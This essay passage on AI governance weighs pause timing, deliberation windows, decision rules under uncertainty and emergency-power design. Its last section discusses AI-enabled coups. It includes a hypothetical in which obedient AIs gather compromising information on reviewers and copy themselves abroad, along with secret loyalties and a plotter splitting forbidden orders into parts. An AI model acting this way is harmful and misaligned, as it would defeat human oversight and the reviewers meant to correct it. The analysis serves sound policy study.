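Chip factories might keep running during a pause in AI training. If the world's stock of AI chips continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, developers would have more than three times as many chips after a one-year pause, and about 36 times as many after three years. They could then immediately train a much larger model, and capabilities would jump. If they caught up completely, the pause would have delayed only the milestones due before it ended, and people would face a more sudden change afterwards.

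Plan A tries to prevent such a jump by controlling the chip supply and raising the limit in steps. It also relies more on adding chips than on finding new algorithms, because algorithms can leak to a secret project much more easily than chips can. The problem is small for short delays. The chip stock grows by about 15 per cent in six weeks, and Anthropic can use its chips for other things in the meantime. A unilateral American pause of several years would be the riskiest, because chips would pile up in the US while rivals kept training.

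### Which forms of deliberation would fit?

The table compares the time that each measure might gain with what people have managed to do in a similar time:

| Measure | Time gained | Deliberation that would fit into it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days | One weekend of a citizens' assembly |
| Waits of 14 days | 2–5 weeks | An emergency law, or a deliberative poll that organisers have already prepared |
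| Waits of 60–90 days | 2–5 months | The Irish assembly's five weekends, if it has already chosen its members |
| Amodei's hoped-for slowdown | 1–2 years | California's AI law, or most of Ireland's process up to the referendum |
| Plan A | 10 years | A law as slow as the EU's AI Act, three times over |

Any extra time would add to the time already left, which is about a year from December 2026 if AI overtakes the best human researchers at the end of 2027. A year is long enough for a law like California's, and for an act of Congress if its members agree as readily as they did on fake nudes. Waits of 60 to 90 days would extend the year to about 14 months, which is still too short for an Irish-style process ending in a referendum or for a law on the European timetable. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is three years too early, both would fit without any slowdown.

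Even if an early forecast is right, there is therefore time to consult people on many decisions. The argument that there is no time is strongest for questions that need a constitutional change or an international treaty, and for dangers that could arrive in the first half of 2027, such as the AI-run network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears. For those, a legislature would have to use emergency powers or adapt a bill that somebody had already drafted, as Britain did in 2020.

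Starting late can waste more time than any of these waits would gain. If a legislature approved a national assembly on AI in January 2027 and the assembly kept to the Irish timetable, it would report in mid-December. It could finish by early April if organisers took six weeks to recruit members, held the sessions over two weeks and allowed a month for the report.

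## How should one decide when the length of the window is unknown?

A citizens' assembly on AI might be in time if it reported in April 2027 and too late if it reported that December, but nobody knows how likely either is. Governments still have to choose whether to make a permanent decision now, deliberate first, or make a stopgap decision, which is a narrow choice with an expiry date and a scheduled wider review.

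### An example with invented losses

Suppose the window is either short (it closes before broad deliberation could finish) or long. Let p be the chance that it is short. The losses below are invented numbers on a scale where 100 is the worst result.

| Choice | Loss if the window is long | Loss if the window is short | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permanent decision now | 20 | 50 | 20 + 30p |
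| Broad deliberation first | 5 | 100 | 5 + 95p |
| Stopgap decision | 12 | 52 | 12 + 40p |

The permanent decision does some harm even in a long window, because a few people made it in a hurry and nobody can correct their mistakes. Deliberation does little harm if there is time for it, but a great deal if events settle the matter first. The stopgap's harm is 12 in a long window, because people have to decide twice and live with a crude rule in between.

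The narrow decision and deliberation have equal expected losses when 20 + 30p = 5 + 95p, which gives p of about 0.23. If these were the only choices, a government should act at once whenever it thought a short window was more than 23 per cent likely. People who argue from urgency usually compare only these two options. The stopgap has a lower expected loss than deliberation when p is above about 0.13 (7 ÷ 55), and a lower one than the narrow decision when p is below 0.80 (8 ÷ 10), so it is the best of the three between those values. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 35 for the narrow decision, 52.5 for deliberation and 32 for the stopgap.

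Two officials who put p at 0.2 and 0.7 would therefore make the same choice, which is useful when forecasts shift by years within months. An official who planned only for the most likely length would be treating p as 0 or 1, and so would never choose the stopgap. Even someone who refuses to estimate p can compare the options with a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. It finds the most by which each option could fall short of the best one, and picks the option for which that number is smallest. Here it picks the stopgap, which could fall short by at most 7, compared with 15 for the narrow decision and 50 for deliberation.

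#### If haste shortens the window

Now suppose that when a government publicly chooses haste, its rivals speed up in response, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy, and p rises by 0.3. If p still stands for the chance before anyone reacts, the narrow decision now loses 20 + 30(p + 0.3), or 29 + 30p. It beats deliberation only when p is above about 0.37 (24 ÷ 65). At p = 0.3, a government that didn't account for its rivals' reaction would expect to lose 29 with the narrow decision and 33.5 with deliberation. After the rivals react, the narrow decision loses 38.

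How the stopgap ranks against the other options depends on how rivals interpret it. If they don't react, it does better than the narrow decision at any p below 0.95. If they treat it as haste and p again rises by 0.3, the stopgap is the best choice only when p is between about 0.35 and 0.50. A government that makes a stopgap decision therefore has a reason to publish the decision's limits and expiry date.

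#### Which assumptions matter most?

The result depends heavily on the loss of 100 for being overtaken by events. If people who were still deliberating could adopt an emergency rule partway through and so lose only 60, the narrow decision would beat deliberation only when p was above 0.60. If the harm from a premature permanent decision in a long window were 40 instead of 20, the original threshold would rise from 0.23 to 0.41.

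People may also disagree about these numbers because they would bear different losses. A company that expected to control the resulting AI might think that a permanent decision in its favour would cost only 5 in a long window. Its expected loss from haste would then be 5 + 45p, which is never more than the loss from deliberation, so it would sincerely conclude that everyone should hurry, however long the window was forecast to be.

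The stopgap's advantage depends on its being temporary. Suppose it has some chance of becoming permanent, and would then lose 30 in a long window because nobody designed it to last. If that chance is above about 41 per cent, the stopgap is not the best choice at any value of p.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a valley, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. A planner who leaves the valley alone can still dam it later, but can't restore it once it is flooded. If better information is on its way, leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

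Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give an example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $200 now, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of about $773 in today's money, because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

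The calculation assumes that the firm will still be able to build next year. If the chance that a rival takes the whole market before then is above about 22 per cent, the expected profit from waiting falls below $600 and the firm should build now. So waiting is worth more when a choice is irreversible and useful information is coming, and less when the option may be lost in the meantime.

Critics of haste can point out that a permanent decision about who controls very capable AI is like flooding the valley. By the summer of 2027, people should also know much better whether progress at Anthropic is still accelerating. Waiting a few months could therefore be valuable if that information would change their decision, whereas another year of arguing about ultimate values might not change it.

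People who argue for urgency can answer that waiting can also remove options, for instance if a thief copies a dangerous model's weights during the debate, or a company uses a faulty model to train its next one. In such cases, acting quickly can keep options open, for example by paying for better security before anyone has agreed on what the model is for.

Both sides can appeal to option value because "waiting" can mean two things. A government can delay a decision while companies continue to build AI, or it can make the companies delay building. If the main danger is that AI will become impossible to control, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours delaying the building. But that delay also causes irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients whom a new treatment would have saved. Option value cannot settle the question until someone compares the permanent losses on each side.

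### Rules for temporary power

Constitutional lawyers have long worked on the similar problem of letting governments act fast in a crisis without letting them keep the extra power. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) begins with the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. The dictator served at most six months and depended on the Senate for money. About ninety men held the post over three centuries, and none stayed beyond the limit.

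Modern constitutions differ on who declares an emergency. *Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions* (2014) explains a distinction that John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino made in 2004. In the executive model, the president or another head of the executive proclaims the emergency and uses the emergency powers, usually with some check by the legislature. In the legislative model, the legislature proclaims the emergency and the executive uses the powers. The legislative model keeps the Roman idea that whoever gains power should not decide that it is necessary.

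Ackerman thinks that replacing an elected leader in the middle of a crisis would be unwise today. He proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" instead:

1. The executive may act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature is not in session.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can then extend the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

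An emergency with the steady support of 65 per cent of legislators would end after about five months. The required share would then come down only as gradually as it had gone up, so if the government declared a new emergency at that point, it would need more than a simple majority. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and the government would have to show those committees every document immediately.

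Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorist attacks, after which panic usually fades. But the danger from AI could grow as models improve. Under the 80 per cent rule, just over a fifth of legislators could then end a safeguard when people needed it most. The escalator therefore suits powers that escape ordinary checks, such as permission to keep a project secret or to ignore a law. It is much less suited to requirements for safety tests, which legislatures can pass and amend in the usual way.

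*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011) attacks Ackerman's plan. One difficulty is that Ackerman would introduce it in the United States by ordinary statute, because he sees no prospect of amending the Constitution. A Congress frightened enough to need the plan's limits could therefore repeal them quickly. But it would have to do so openly, which some legislators might find harder than letting an emergency continue unnoticed.

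### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

American law shows how an expiry date can fail. In the early 1970s, senators discovered that a state of emergency from the Korean War was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Senate in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024) that renewal had become the default and that emergencies had lasted close to a decade on average.

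The oldest national emergency listed in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* began in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025. The list also includes a 1980 emergency that nobody appears ever to have renewed or ended. Another, about Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but the president had already declared a new one that protected the same property.

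The Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, which should have produced more than 90 rounds of review by 2024. But before 2019, members had introduced just one resolution to end an emergency. The Supreme Court also weakened this check in 1983, when it ruled that Congress could not end an emergency by its own vote alone. The president can veto such a resolution, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

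Goitein also gives reasons not to exaggerate. Of the 79 emergencies that presidents had declared by May 2024, 72 mainly imposed economic sanctions on foreigners, a use Congress had long accepted. Presidents had never used nearly 70 per cent of the powers that an emergency makes available. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump* (2026) reports that the number of declarations had reached 91 by February 2026, with more than half still in effect. One check still worked that month, when the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose sweeping tariffs.

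In the invented example, a stopgap was never the best choice if it had more than a 41 per cent chance of becoming permanent. The American rate is above or below that figure depending on which emergencies are counted. In 2024, 43 of the 79 emergencies, or 54 per cent, were still in force. But Goitein lists nine uses of emergency powers outside ordinary sanctions since 1990, and describes two of them, or 22 per cent, as "permanent emergencies". Those two concerned Cuba and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even a justified emergency can later be used for other purposes. In 2017, Trump used the 2001 emergency to deal with a shortage of Air Force pilots.

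*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency across countries and found that 115, or 13 per cent, were unlawful because governments declared them improperly, ran them in breach of the constitution or kept them going beyond the legal limit. This figure understates how often emergencies last too long, because a government can renew one for decades without breaking any law, as American presidents have done. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because some governments ignore a procedure they find too difficult.

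The pandemic reversed part of that pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *This Time is Different?*, reported that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media, and that many issued executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute similarly describes a long series of presidential orders in India that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Strict rules for official emergencies do little if a government can get the same powers without declaring one.

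Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy's usual annual risk were 4 per cent, it would be 7 per cent during an emergency. The crises themselves probably explain some of the difference, since riots or a collapsing economy might make a country less democratic anyway. Leaders who already want more power may also be quicker to declare an emergency.

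### Six tests for a claim of urgency

This evidence suggests what to ask of anyone who says that AI leaves no time for the usual procedures:

1. Which decision is urgent, what event would make it irreversible, and roughly when might that happen? "AI is moving fast" does not answer this.
2. Has somebody who would gain no power from the emergency agreed that there is one?
3. Can opponents see the evidence, at least in confidence? Anthropic, for example, could show legislators from both parties the evidence that it removed from METR's public report.
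4. Would a smaller measure meet the same deadline?
5. Does the measure end unless people vote to continue it, and does each renewal need wider support than the last?
6. What observation would show that the claim was wrong, and by what date?

The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws does badly on these tests. Its supporters named no event that had to come first, and the ban would have lasted longer than any window of a few years. President Trump's executive order against state laws fails the test about who decides, because he both declared the need and gave himself the means to act on it.

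Amodei's proposed waiting period does better. It names an event, each wait expires automatically, and a government agency, not the company, would decide whether to extend it. But later extensions would be no harder to get than earlier ones. Legislators could fix this by requiring a court or an oversight committee to approve any extension beyond a set length.

A claim that fails the tests may still be true. Officials who learned of an imminent attack might have no time to persuade anyone. Ackerman's scheme allows for that by letting the executive act alone for a week or two, after which officials would have to give their reasons.

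### Is obedient AI a true stopgap?

Instruction-following AI looks like a good candidate for a stopgap because it leaves the choice of values open. The people in charge could later tell the system to act on whatever an assembly or legislature decided, whereas a system with fixed values might resist the change.

A stopgap also needs a review that the people using the power cannot prevent, and obedient AI could help them to prevent it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought, examine how a small group, or even one person, might seize a country with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. They think that the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. They describe three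 dangers:

- An AI workforce could be loyal only to the people at the top, who would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants.
- An AI could have a secret loyalty to one person that others would struggle to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

Suppose a legislature lets a company use obedient AIs as researchers for six months and schedules a review for June. In April the chief executive orders the AIs to find compromising information about the reviewers and copy themselves to servers abroad. The AIs would do both, and by June the reviewers might have no real power to change anything.

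How likely this is depends on how far ahead one group gets. A company with a few months' lead would face rivals with nearly equal AI, as well as courts and police. Competition between companies offers less protection against a head of state, who already commands an army and could buy AI from all of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems with several parties.

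A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* expects an attempted coup to make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the means to seize power and could hardly use large numbers of people to control it at the same time. On this view, the danger from human plotters adds to the danger from AI rather than replacing it. The commenter does find a successful coup reassuring in one way. If AI systems strong enough to take over a country did so on one person's orders and then handed that person the power, their alignment would seem to be working.

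Herd wants few people to control AI that can improve itself, while Davidson and colleagues fear exclusive control. Several institutions could partly meet both concerns by sharing control of the same system, so that none of them could use it alone for anything dangerous. Giving each institution its own copy would protect against a single ruler, but more people would then control self-improving AI, which Herd wants to avoid.

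Herd would also have the system put shutdown orders above everything else, so it matters who can give one. If only the company's leaders can, the reviewers cannot stop the system. A better stopgap would let the reviewers shut the system down on their own authority and have it refuse any order to deceive them, block the review or make a successor loyal to one person. These exceptions do specify a few values, but people who disagree about abortion or animal welfare could still agree on them.

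Such refusals would not be enough, because a plotter could split a forbidden order into harmless-looking parts. The plotter might ask for a list of staff with server access, and separately for a new rota that left one person in charge at night. Outside reviewers would need a complete record of the orders to see how they fitted together. They would also need reliable tests for hidden loyalties, though the science behind such tests is still immature.

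Obedient AI also differs from ordinary emergency powers in what remains after they expire. A Roman dictator lost command of the army when his term ended, but a company whose permission to use an AI expires still has the model and everything it has learned from it. The law therefore has to specify what happens if nobody votes to renew the permission. A company that may continue in the meantime gains from every delay to the review, while having to return to its previous model gives it a reason to cooperate.

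Fixed review dates may also suit AI badly, because six months of unusually fast progress could take a system far beyond what the legislature had approved. Reviews could instead be tied to gains in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a review after every seven points would happen about twice a year. If that pace doubled, reviews would happen every three months, which is about as fast as a citizens' assembly could report even with its briefing papers ready in advance.
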